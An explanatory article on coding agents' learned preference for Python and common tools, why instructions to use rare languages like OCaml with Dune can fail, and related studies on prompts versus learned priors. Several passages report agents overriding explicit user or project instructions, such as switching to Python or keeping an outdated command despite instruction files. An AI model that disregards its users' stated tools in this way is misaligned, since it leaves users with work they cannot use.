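# Learned tool preferences versus instructions to use rare languages and tools in coding agents

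## What a learned tool preference is, and how an instruction can fail against it

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until a programming task is done. Its training text contains far more Python and bash (the usual Linux command shell) than most other languages and tools, and it tends to pick the common ones when nobody names a tool. This tendency is a learned tool preference, and it can lead the agent to use a common tool even when the user names a different one. Suppose a user asks for a small program that counts the error lines in a log file, written in OCaml, a compiled functional language with relatively few users, and built with Dune, an OCaml build system. The agent finds an empty directory, writes `count.py`, runs it, gets the right number and reports the task complete.

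The user still cannot use the work, because a Python script is outside the project's toolchain, the combination of language, compiler, package manager, test runner and shell it uses. Dune's *Quickstart* describes a project with a `dune-project` file at the top, a `dune` file in each source directory and code in `.ml` files. `dune build` compiles the project, `dune test` runs its tests and `dune exec` runs the program. OCaml with Dune is a minority toolchain, meaning one that is rare in public code compared with its common alternatives.

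### Where the preference comes from

Language models learn by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training shifts those probabilities toward the token that actually follows. *RLP* (2025), which proposes adding a reward to this objective, describes it as the standard one for pretraining, the first phase of training, in which the model processes a very large body of text. If requests for a small script in that text are mostly followed by Python, the model learns to give Python a high probability after such a request. A choice's prior is the probability the model gives it when the prompt contains no instruction about that choice. The rest of the prompt still affects the prior, so OCaml should have a much higher prior in a directory full of `.ml` files than in an empty one.

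Training data contains far more code in some languages than in others. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) cite The Stack v2, a public collection of source code. Without duplicates, it holds around 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 gigabytes of Rust, and even less OCaml. They suppose that the private training sets behind commercial models are similar, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Researchers call a language with little training code "low-resource" and one with practically none "no-resource".

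Developers sometimes increase Python's share of the training data further. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a set of code repositories in 14 languages, used in a training stage after the main pretraining run. Python's natural share of the tokens was 23.5 percent, and the recipe raises it to 31 percent. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a comparable stage with 41.9 billion tokens of Python pull requests (proposed code changes) and 26.7 billion tokens from a general set of popular repositories. The stated purpose of the Python portion is to match the benchmarks.

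Post-training, the later tuning on examples, preferences and rewards, can both help and hinder an instruction to use a rare language. Much of a model's ability to follow instructions comes from this phase, so it is the main reason to expect that "use OCaml" will work at all. But one of its methods, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt tasks and raises the probability of the attempts that earned a reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, points out that it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. An agent that solves all its practice tasks in Python is never rewarded for building an OCaml project with Dune. The resulting preference appears in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025), where the models tested favoured Python when the language was left open.

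### What surrounds the model

An agent also has a harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, its tools and the results of its commands. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation "agent = model + harness". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven production systems, uses the same equation. The harness makes it harder to infer a learned preference from an agent's behaviour. Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest of the eleven at roughly 100 lines, gives the model only one tool, bash, so an agent that does everything through bash in that harness is not showing evidence of a learned preference for it.

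Standing instructions for a project usually arrive in a context file, which the harness loads into the prompt. AGENTS.md is an open format for such files, used in more than 60,000 open-source projects. Its sample file lists commands like `pnpm install` and `pnpm test`, which use pnpm, an alternative to JavaScript's default package manager, npm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a similar file named CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness passes the file's contents to the model as a user message after the system prompt. They are treated as context rather than enforced configuration, with no guarantee of strict compliance. The documentation recommends a hook for any rule that must hold. A hook is a shell command that the harness itself runs at a fixed point, whatever the model decides. A written request to use Dune isn't enforced this way, so it works only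 to the extent that it makes the model more likely to choose Dune.

Related research covers conflicts of fact. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's parametric knowledge as its response to a query with no added context. A context-memory conflict arises when the prompt contradicts that response, for instance by stating that a familiar Python function is deprecated. A request to count error lines in OCaml contradicts nothing the model has learned, because Python is still a good way to do it. The model has a prior against following the instruction but no reason to doubt it, so findings about disputed facts may not fully carry over to tool choice.

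### Three failures that look alike

Users who say that an agent ignored their toolchain may be describing any of three failures, and each takes different evidence to establish.

The plainest failure is using the wrong tool, where the result uses something other than what the user asked for, as `count.py` does. A reviewer can detect this from the finished files, but not from their names alone, because an `.ml` file may only launch a Python script. A reliable test is to build and run the result on a machine without Python.

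Sometimes the agent produces genuine OCaml but takes a detour through a familiar tool first. This is visible only in the trajectory, the full log of the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs. In one run that Wu and colleagues describe, the model Qwen spent 12 turns on a Python solution before it wrote the OCaml one. Their prompt named the target language and the test command but didn't rule out Python, so the model broke no instruction. A detour can even be a mark of skill. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) found in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* that the strongest agents often write Python programs that generate code in the requested language, and that forbidding this sharply lowers their scores on the hardest languages. A detour is a failure if the user wrote "use only OCaml tools" or if company policy keeps Python off the machine.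 Otherwise it just takes extra time and tokens.

Poor use is a separate failure in which the agent picks the right tool but handles it badly, with code that does not compile, invented library functions or a malformed `dune` file. It shows up as repeated failed builds or tests in the requested language, on a task the same model can solve in Python. Gemma, another model that Wu and colleagues ran, followed the instruction to use OCaml but lacked the skill to carry it out, and at times kept resubmitting identical code that the compiler had already rejected.

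One of these failures can lead to another within a single session. An agent may start in OCaml, get many compile errors and switch to Python, leaving finished files that look as though it never tried OCaml. The order of events in the trajectory shows whether it did. A firmer instruction might help an agent that never tried OCaml, but would do little for one that tried and could not get its code to compile.

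### A simple model of override strength

How strong does an instruction have to be to beat a low prior? A rough answer uses odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

odds after the instruction = prior odds × strength of the instruction

The multiplier, called the override strength, measures how far the instruction shifts the odds from the model's prior. If the strength is 1,000, a tool with a prior of 3 percent goes from odds of 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031, to odds of about 31. The model then uses the tool with probability 31/32, or about 97 percent. The same instruction raises a tool with a prior of 0.01 percent from odds of about 0.0001 to about 0.1, so the model uses it with probability 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent.

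| Prior of the requested tool | After strength 1,000 | After strength 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 91% |

These figures illustrate the shape of the relationship, and nobody has measured an override strength of 1,000 for any real instruction. A model follows an instruction more often than not once the instruction's strength exceeds the odds against the tool, which for rare tools is roughly one divided by the prior. Rarity has little effect on compliance among fairly common tools. At strength 1,000, compliance falls by less than three percentage points when the prior drops from 30 percent to 3 percent, then by another 88 points when the prior drops to 0.01 percent. An experiment that compared Python with Java could therefore find near-perfect compliance without showing whether a model would comply when told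 to use OCaml.

The formula is Bayes' rule, and it has some empirical support. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) write it in logarithms, with the log odds of a behaviour after the prompt equal to its prior log odds plus a term for the evidence in the prompt. They fitted a model of this form to Llama-3.1-8B, and its predictions for held-out cases had an average correlation of 0.98 with the real output across five sets of questions. Those were yes-or-no questions about personality and outlook, and the evidence was up to 128 worked examples, so the support for tool instructions is indirect. The fit also required each further example to shift the log odds less than the one before. If instructions behave likewise, stating the same rule in three places shifts the log odds less than three times as much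 as stating it once.

The most doubtful assumption in the table is that strength is the same for every tool. Under Bayes' rule, strength measures how much more often the instruction's words appear with the requested tool than with anything else. The words "write this in OCaml" rarely appear with anything except OCaml. A rare tool's name may add enough strength to cancel the tool's low prior, and a model would then comply equally well with requests for OCaml and for Python. But a model trained on few such requests may have learned the link between the words and the tool poorly. We can't tell from theory which effect is larger.

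The risk of a slip grows over a session because an agent chooses a tool many times, such as when it creates a file, runs a test or inspects some output. If each step carries a 1 percent chance of slipping to the familiar tool, the chance of at least one slip in 40 steps is about 33 percent (1 − 0.99^40), and by step 69 a slip is more likely than not. Forty steps is a realistic length, since Wu and colleagues capped their runs there. The 97 percent from the table is high for a single choice, but at that rate only about 30 percent of 40-step sessions would be free of slips if the agent had to choose a tool at every step.

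This too is an illustration, and it assumes independent steps with a constant rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for errors in long tasks and then shows where it fails. In the paper's experiments, models made more errors once their own earlier errors were in the prompt, although models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Tool choices could depend on one another in either direction. A leftover Python file makes the next Python command more likely, and a working Dune project should do the same for OCaml. At a 1 percent rate per step, the share of sessions with a slip could range from 1 percent, if all the slips fell in the same few sessions, to 40 percent, if no session had more than one. The 33 percent from independent steps is near the top of that range. It is the share of sessions with a detour,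 not a failed task, since an agent can run one Python command at step 12 and still deliver sound OCaml at step 40.

### What would prove an override by the prior

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, report four attempts to have AI agents produce machine-learning papers with little human help. They write that the models "consistently overrode explicit instructions" with patterns presumably memorised in training. Claude Code kept using an outdated command for Modal, a cloud computing service, even though the project's instruction files and the updated documentation called for the newer one. A strong prior would produce this behaviour, but so would other causes, and we can't distinguish between them from a case study. Trehan and Chopra did not try an equally worded instruction for a popular tool, or test separately whether the agent could use the newer command correctly.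 They also note that after an error the agent would often blame the library imports and return to the versions it knew from training. This is as consistent with the agent retreating from difficulty as with it overriding the instruction.

Proving that a learned tool preference causes an instruction to fail requires showing that compliance falls as the requested tool gets rarer, with the instruction's wording and the model's skill held constant. Wording is easier to control than skill, because the same sentence can stay in the same place in the prompt, with only the tool's name changed.

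Skill is harder to hold constant, because a model usually uses a tool badly if it is rare in the training text. An experimenter can remove Python from the machine, keep only the tasks the model then completes in OCaml, and restore Python to see which language the model chooses. Another method is to compare tools that differ in popularity but barely in difficulty. The commands `pnpm install` and `npm install` differ by one letter, so if an agent runs the second after being told to use the first, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

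Researchers also need to measure how rarely a model chooses a tool without being told to. They can run the task without the instruction and count the model's choices, but this works only for common tools. Twist and colleagues drew 100 responses from each model for every project description, and a tool with a prior of 0.01 percent would have a 1 percent chance of appearing even once in a sample of that size. For such rare tools, researchers have to read the model's token probabilities, if the developer exposes them, or estimate rarity from the amount of public code that uses the tool.

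A useful control is an instruction that has nothing to do with tools, such as a rule about indentation. If an agent ignores that rule as often as it ignores the instruction to use Dune, either it has a general problem following instructions or its harness never loaded the instruction file.

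## What models choose when nobody names a language

Twist and colleagues gave eight models programming tasks that didn't specify a language and counted how often they used each language. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and four models with downloadable weights (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM). The newest dates from November 2024, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models. The researchers sent each prompt in a fresh session with no system prompt, project files or tools, so the results describe single answers in a chat rather than the choices of a coding agent inside an existing project.

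### Short tasks

The first test used six public benchmarks with tasks described in ordinary English. Twist and colleagues dropped every task that mentioned one of the 50 most popular languages, kept at most 200 tasks per benchmark (about 1,100 in total) and collected three answers to each. Depending on the model, Python appeared in at least one answer for 90 to 97 percent of the tasks. The paper also describes this range as Python's share of all solutions, but its table counts tasks, and one task can count toward several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Python on the smallest share of tasks, 89.8 percent, and used Java on 7.3 percent and JavaScript on 7.1 percent.

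Some of Python's lead comes from the tasks. The AixBench benchmark takes its descriptions from comments on Java methods in public repositories. On those tasks, both Claude models used Java more often than Python, and the other six models used Java on 19 to 39 percent of them, although no description named the language. The CoNaLa benchmark consists of Stack Overflow questions with Python solutions, and every model used Python on at least 97.5 percent of its tasks. The wording of a description seems to reflect the language its author had in mind, and four of the six benchmarks were originally Python collections.

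CodeContests is a fairer test, because its published solutions are in C++, Java and Python. The models still used Python on 94 to 100 percent of its tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used C++ on 19.5 percent and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 15 percent, but no other model used it on more than 6 percent. So the preference for Python is real, though the overall figure of 90 to 97 percent probably overstates it somewhat.

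### Projects that suit other languages

Python is a sensible choice for a short exercise, so a high share of Python answers there doesn't show that a model has chosen badly. The second test used five projects for which Twist and colleagues considered Python a poor fit: a web server for many simultaneous requests, a cross-platform graphical application, a low-latency trading platform, a library for running tasks in parallel, and a command-line tool for system-level programming. The prompts asked the model to "write the initial code" and named no language. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, for a total of 4,000 answers across 40 combinations of model and project.

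Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations, and JavaScript came second with 8. None of the 4,000 answers used Rust, a compiled language known for speed and memory safety.

The count of 23 depends on the authors' view of which languages suit each project, and some of those views are debatable. Many developers would accept Python for a graphical application, or for a first prototype of almost anything. Python is most clearly a poor fit for the trading platform, because the prompt asks for low latency and Python is slow. Seven of the eight models still used Python more than any other language for it, six of them in at least 96 of their 100 answers. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly wrote Java or C++. Most models preferred JavaScript for the web server, so the default varies with the kind of project.

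How much the complete absence of Rust tells us about its prior depends on how the models sampled their answers. Three of the open models ran with a cut-off that discards the least probable tokens at every step. Qwen-2.5-Coder, for example, kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 80 percent of the probability. If Python alone had 85 percent at the point of choice, this cut-off would remove every other language, even one with a prior of 10 percent. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran without a cut-off. Their 2,000 answers without Rust put its average prior across these projects below about 0.15 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Rust is well known and suits several of these projects, so OCaml's prior could easily be too low to detect by counting answers.

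Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model strays from its most probable token, made little difference to the choice of language. Twist and colleagues repeated the project test with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder at four temperatures from 0 to 1.5. GPT-4o-mini used slightly more languages at the highest setting, and Qwen-2.5-Coder showed no consistent change. The repeat also showed that the result for any single combination of model and project can be unreliable. Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote the parallel library in C++ in all 100 answers of the main test, at a temperature of 0.7, but in the repeat it used Python in 69 percent of answers at 0.5 and 56 percent at 1.0. Temperature can hardly explain the difference, since 0.7 lies between those two settings, so something else must have differed between the runs.

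### Recommending one language and writing another

The models chose Python even though they could name languages better suited to these projects. Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best languages for the same five projects and averaged three rankings. All eight models ranked Rust in their top three for the web server, but none of them ever wrote it in Rust. GPT-4o-mini ranked Python eighth for that project but used it in 28 percent of its answers.

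Models used the language they ranked first more than any other in only 7 of the 40 combinations, which the paper reports as models contradicting their own recommendations 83 percent of the time. This measure is strict because a model that ranks C++ first and Rust second would count as contradicting itself if it wrote Rust. The paper also compares the full rankings and finds no significant correlation for any language task, but most models used only one to three languages per project, so the test had little chance of finding one.

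In an appendix, the authors tried to close the gap by adding a sentence to the prompt. One version told the model to think step by step about which language to use, another to double-check its reasoning about the language, and a third to list the best languages first and then use the list. None of the sentences named a language. For the two models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder, the top-ranked language had been the most used in 3 of 10 combinations with the original prompt. With the added sentences it was the most used in 23 of 30. The change for GPT-4o-mini was especially large when it listed the languages first:

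| Project | Language GPT-4o-mini ranked first | Use with the original prompt | Use after listing languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent web server | Go | 2% | 98% |
| Graphical application | JavaScript | 72% | 96% |
| Trading platform | C++ | 0% | 100% |
| Parallel task library | C++ | 1% | 37% |
| System-level tool | C | 23% | 100% |

For the parallel library, most of the remaining answers were in Rust, whose share rose from 0 to 61 percent. For the trading platform, Python's share fell from 100 percent to 0.

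The effect likely occurs because a model's earlier output shapes what it predicts next. Once it has written that C++ is the best choice for a trading platform, C++ code becomes a far more probable continuation. A model can thus be easy to shift toward a language it almost never chooses by default, if it has already learned to connect that language with the task. The same may not hold for a language that no list would rank near the top, such as OCaml for a small log-counting script. If asked for the best language for that script, the model might still choose Python.

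The result also suggests that newer models may behave differently. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and if they consider which language to use while reasoning, they are doing what the added sentences asked for without being told. They may then use Python less often for trading platforms and web servers, but the effect on short scripts could be small because Python is usually a good choice for those.

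### Libraries and cloud services

Models show similar preferences among libraries within a single language. Twist and colleagues asked eight models to solve 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming problems, using at least one external library. All eight favoured the same three libraries: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. In 35 to 45 percent of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, depending on the model, the benchmark's own solution didn't use it. These imports weren't necessarily errors, because a task can have several good solutions and the prompt required the model to import something. But each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries over hundreds of tasks, out of the many thousands available for Python.

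The models also favoured older libraries over newer rivals. They used pandas, released in 2010, on 58 percent of the tasks and never used Polars, a similar library from 2020 that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast. When asked for a web server in Python, the models used Flask (2010) in 88 percent of answers and FastAPI (2018) in 9 percent.

Nearly all the FastAPI answers came from Anthropic's two models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask, by 48 percent to 39. A preference for an older library can therefore be weaker in one model than in another. Stars are a rough sign of recent enthusiasm, but training text accumulates over years, so a library that recently became popular will have less training text about it than its stars suggest.

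In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found comparable preferences for companies' services. They gave seven models 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of application, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one. The median was 0.80. In the most lopsided case, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6 percent of its speech recognition programs.

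Some prompts contained code that already used a particular service, which makes them closer to an instruction. The models replaced that service with another provider's in 2 percent of such cases. The rate was only 0.3 percent when the user asked for unit tests or a new function, and highest for debugging and for translation from Python into Java. Some replacements in translated code may have been unavoidable, because more of these services support Python than Java. Even so, the models nearly always kept the provider already in the user's code, despite strongly preferring certain providers (a Gini index of 0.80).

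In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) put 60 questions about developer tools to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, each running as a coding agent in five code repositories. When asked in English, the three models mostly agreed, and Western tools made up about 96 percent of their first choices. Kimi K3's most frequent recommendation for a language-model service was Claude, a competitor's product. The models' choices changed when the same questions were asked in Chinese. Models from different companies evidently still shared preferences in 2026, at least for tools, but these preferences depend on more than the technical content of the request.

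*The Invisible Lottery* extends this to the choice of algorithm. Across 46,535 controlled runs, incidental words or metadata in the prompt could change which algorithm a model used, even when every version passed the same tests. A preference measured with one wording may therefore not hold with another. To estimate how strongly a model prefers Python, researchers would need to reword the request as well as repeat it.

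### Does the amount of training code explain the preference?

The best public figures don't support the simplest explanation for the Python default, which is that models have read more Python than anything else. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which introduced both the code collection and a family of open models trained on it, lists 480 gigabytes of collected Java, 277 of JavaScript, 204 of C++ and 191 of Python. The amounts of Java and Python that Wu and colleagues cite are roughly equal because the developers cut Java and JavaScript to 200 gigabytes each before training, to balance the most common languages more evenly.

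Among the seven largest languages in that list, Python accounts for 12 percent of the code before the cut and 15 percent after it. A model that chose among them in proportion to their volume would write Python about one time in seven. A model that exaggerated small differences and always picked the most common language wouldn't produce the gap either, because Python ranks fourth both before and after the cut.

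There are two reasons not to reject the frequency explanation outright. First, the companies behind most of the models that Twist and colleagues tested have not published their training data, which may hold a larger share of Python. Second, gigabytes are a crude measure of how often a model has seen a language chosen. Java programs tend to be longer than Python programs for the same task, so a gigabyte of Java contains fewer programs. Most Java code also sits in a file or repository where the language is already settled, so a model learns from it to continue Java with more Java, but learns little about which language to choose when an English request names none.

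For that, the model needs text in which an English description comes directly before code, and here Python has an advantage that the totals don't show. Computational notebooks, which alternate explanations with blocks of code, are one source of such text. For one of its datasets, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* kept only notebooks marked as Python and paired each block of code with the text immediately before it. The paper calls the result "a natural instruction pair". The dataset has 14.7 billion tokens, only about 2 percent of the size of the main code collection, but every pair trains a model to follow an English explanation with Python. The developers also added 580,000 Python notebooks from Kaggle, a data science platform.

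Frequency could therefore still explain the preference, if the relevant frequency is how often each language follows an English request. Twist and colleagues compared the models' choices only with the overall popularity of languages, so they did not test this possibility. They noted that Python did not have the most GitHub contributors until 2024, and inferred that model developers probably favour Python when they assemble training data, or encourage it in later training. The first part of that inference is plausible, but the popularity figures alone don't require it, because a balanced sample of GitHub could still contain far more English requests paired with Python than with Java.

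Market share is a poor guide to which cloud provider a model prefers. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Amazon 32 percent of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23 percent. In the cloud-hosting code that their seven models wrote, Amazon's services appeared in more than 30 percent of programs and Azure's in only 2 percent. But market share measures what companies pay for, and much of what they run never appears in public code, so we can't tell from this mismatch whether the cause is the training text or a later stage of training.

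### The case for post-training and benchmarks

Some developers have added Python on purpose. *StarCoder*, the predecessor of StarCoder 2, began as a base model trained on a trillion tokens and was then trained on another 35 billion tokens of Python. The recipes mentioned earlier that raise Python's share between pretraining and post-training do something similar. Such a stage can have a large effect for its size because it comes late, when less training remains to dilute it. It also makes it harder to tell whether pretraining or post-training is responsible for a preference for Python, since it uses ordinary next-token prediction but serves a narrower purpose.

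Benchmarks give developers a reason to focus on Python. Wu and colleagues note that researchers test models' programming ability most often in Python, so a developer who wants high scores gains most from improving a model's Python. Benchmarks can also supply training data. StarCoder 2's training set included 5,000 problems from APPS, one of the six benchmarks in the language test, each with a Python solution. But it also included more than 200,000 examples in Lua, Racket and OCaml, which other researchers had produced by translating Python functions and checking the translations with tests.

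Reinforcement learning could strengthen the preference without anyone intending it. Suppose a model can answer practice problems in any language and is rewarded when its program passes the tests. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* finds that models succeed more often in common languages, so the model's Python programs would be rewarded more often, and training would make it more likely to choose Python again. A modest initial lead could grow into near-exclusive use. If so, the default reflects skill as well as habit, and overriding it for a rare language might make the code less reliable.

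The gap between recommendations and code fits this account but doesn't prove it. Post-training could teach a model to answer coding requests in Python without changing its knowledge that C++ suits trading platforms. But pretraining alone could produce the same gap if the model learned what to recommend mostly from articles comparing languages' strengths, and how to write code mostly from tutorials and notebooks, which often use Python.

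Models tend to favor similar languages on benchmark tasks, but this similarity could come from pretraining or post-training. Twist and colleagues ranked languages by how often each model used them on these tasks, then compared the rankings for each pair of models. The median correlation was 0.54, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. The researchers attribute the similarity to shared training data, such as public GitHub code, and the differences to each developer's own choices. But developers also share benchmarks, and many use similar post-training methods, which could also make their models similar. On the five projects, where the models had more freedom, few pairs showed a significant correlation.

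All eight models in the study had already gone through post-training, so its results can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. The most direct test would compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the post-trained version of the same model. An experimenter could give both versions the same English request, followed by the marker that opens a code block, and measure the probability of each language name coming next. If the base model already gave Python 95 percent, post-training could not have created the preference. If the base model gave Python 30 percent and the post-trained version gave it 95, most of the preference would come from post-training.

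A base model is sensitive to the style of the text it continues, so the experiment would need several prompt formats, such as a forum question, a project description and a chat. Otherwise a difference between the two versions might reflect only how each responds to a particular format. To separate the effect of the volume of code from that of the number of English-to-code pairs, researchers would have to train small models on mixtures that vary one while holding the other fixed.

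### From a default to an instruction

All these tests measure which language a model chooses by default, so they can't measure how reliably it follows an instruction to use a different one. Two models might both write Python 99 percent of the time when no language is named, yet one might switch to OCaml whenever a user asks for it while the other often fails to.

The studies contain some hints that instructions partly work. Twist and colleagues reran the library test on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder with several wordings. Making external libraries optional, or not mentioning them, barely changed how often the models used the popular ones. Telling the models to use only the standard library "unless strictly necessary" clearly reduced that use, although the remaining imports came from the same familiar set. The instruction allowed exceptions, so these imports did not necessarily violate it.

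Zhang and colleagues tested a firmer instruction on a small set of prompts, deliberately chosen to include many cases that trigger replacement. Without the instruction, the seven models replaced the user's service about 30 percent of the time on average. Telling them to use that specific service lowered the average to about 10 percent, with rates ranging from 3 percent for Llama-3.1-405b to 15 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. A general request to be fair and objective raised the rate in every model.

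The evidence on whether models follow instructions to use a particular language is mixed. *Programming Language Confusion* (2025) tested ten models and found that they sometimes wrote in the wrong language despite explicit instructions, most notably by falling back on Python. But the programmer Armin Ronacher reports that people who might not previously have chosen Rust now publish Rust code written with language models. In *Fast and Hard Code* (2026), he also points to new projects from Cloudflare and Vercel in Zig, a much less common language than Rust. As far as he can tell, these were largely written with the help of language models. Failed attempts would rarely become public, so these successes are little evidence of how often such instructions work, but they do show that a model that defaults to Python can produce substantial software in another language when a developer asks for it.

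## Experiments that set the prompt against what the model learned

Most experiments that set a prompt against what a model has learned have tested factual knowledge rather than tool preferences. The experimenter asks the model a question, records its answer, then asks again with a statement added to the prompt that contradicts that answer. The experimenter then counts how often the model follows the statement and how often it keeps its first answer.

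### Replacing the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used a variant in which the first answer also came with a passage. They took questions paired with a passage that contained the answer, and replaced that answer throughout the passage. In one altered passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

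memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

The ratio excludes answers that matched neither the passage nor what the model had learned. Such answers were common, so a ratio of 20 percent doesn't mean that 80 percent of answers followed the passage.

The main model was T5, which the researchers had trained further on a set of questions with retrieved passages. On questions from that set, the ratio rose from under 15 percent for the version with 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent for the version with 11 billion. When the researchers inserted a different person's name into the passage, the model gave that name more often if the person had more Wikipedia page views, though this pattern was weaker for questions whose answers had not appeared in training. This test is the study's closest parallel to a request for a rare tool.

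T5's behavior depended heavily on how it had learned to use passages. Versions trained with less relevant passages ignored the altered ones more often, presumably because they had learned that passages were unreliable. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a memorization ratio below 3.6 percent on questions from the same source for a model trained with many passages at once. So how strongly the prompt overrides a memorized answer depends on what training has taught the model about its prompt, as well as on how firmly it has memorized the answer.

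### Orders that go against a familiar pattern

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the winning tasks, including a group they call "strong prior" tasks. Some of these resemble a tool instruction more closely than a question about history does, because the prompt gives an order:

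- Memo Trap asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to prefer "heavy" to "fonder".
- Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake.
- Redefine sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit.

People found these tasks trivial and agreed with the intended answer on every sampled example. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell with model size in most families, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in each family did worse than the smallest. Training models to follow instructions didn't reliably help. On Resisting Correction, the decline with size was steeper in two families that had this training.

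McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. A small model that has barely learned the saying has only a weak tendency to finish it with the usual word instead of "heavy". But most of the models had only been pretrained, and the test compared the probabilities of two fixed continuations rather than having a chat model write the sentence.

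*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test built from Python code. Python lets a programmer swap the names of two built-in functions with a line such as `len, print = print, len`. After that line, `print` measures length and `len` prints. The researchers took 1,000 functions from public repositories, put a swap in front of each, and compared the probabilities that models assigned to the original function body and to a body corrected for the swap. Every model tested preferred the original, wrong body.

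In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models preferred the incorrect program more strongly. CodeGen changed little with size, and the results for FLAN-T5 were erratic. OpenAI's Codex improved with size, but the comparison included only two Codex models. CodeGen models with extra Python training did worse than the multi-language models they came from, as expected if the extra Python had strengthened the prior. Chat models had to pick the correct program from a pair, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Anthropic's models were right 10 to 18 percent of the time, and OpenAI's less than 4 percent.

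These failures may have more than one cause. Nothing in the prompt stated in English that the names had changed, so the model had to understand the swap and keep applying it. The original bodies were also public on GitHub, so some models may have memorized them word for word. A request for OCaml is easier to follow because it is explicit and doesn't change the meaning of familiar words.

### Measuring how far a prompt shifts the answer

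Counting answers shows only whether the model switched. A prompt that raises the probability of OCaml from 0.01 to 40 percent has had a large effect, yet the model's most probable choice is still Python. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, propose a persuasion score that uses all the probabilities. For a question q and an added piece of text c, it is:

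persuasion(c, q) = sum over all answers a of p(a | c, q) × ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

Here p(a | q) is the probability of an answer without the text in the prompt, and p(a | c, q) is its probability with the text included. The score is measured in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms, and is 0 when the text does not change the probabilities.

Suppose a model would write the log-counting script in Python with probability 0.97 and in OCaml with probability 0.03, and the instruction "use OCaml" reverses these figures. The score is 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.03) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.97), or about 3.3 nats. (Strictly, p(a | q) is an average over all the texts that might precede the question. The example uses the choice without an instruction, which is close to that average if few of those texts mention OCaml.)

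A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over possible texts, weighted by how likely each text is:

susceptibility(q) = sum over all texts c of p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

A low score means that the model's answer barely depends on what the prompt adds.

The persuasion score differs from override strength, the factor by which an instruction multiplies the odds. An instruction with a fixed strength of 1,000 gets very different scores depending on the prior:

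| Prior of the requested tool | Use after the instruction | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.8% | 1.2 nats |
| 3% | 97% | 3.3 nats |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2.8 nats |
| 0.01% | 9% | 0.5 nats |

The score is low in the first row because the model had little left to change, and low in the last row because the instruction mostly failed. The score also doesn't show the direction of the change, so an instruction that pushed the model away from OCaml could score just as high. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted score, which measures how far a text moves the probabilities toward a chosen answer. The targeted score is more useful for tool instructions.

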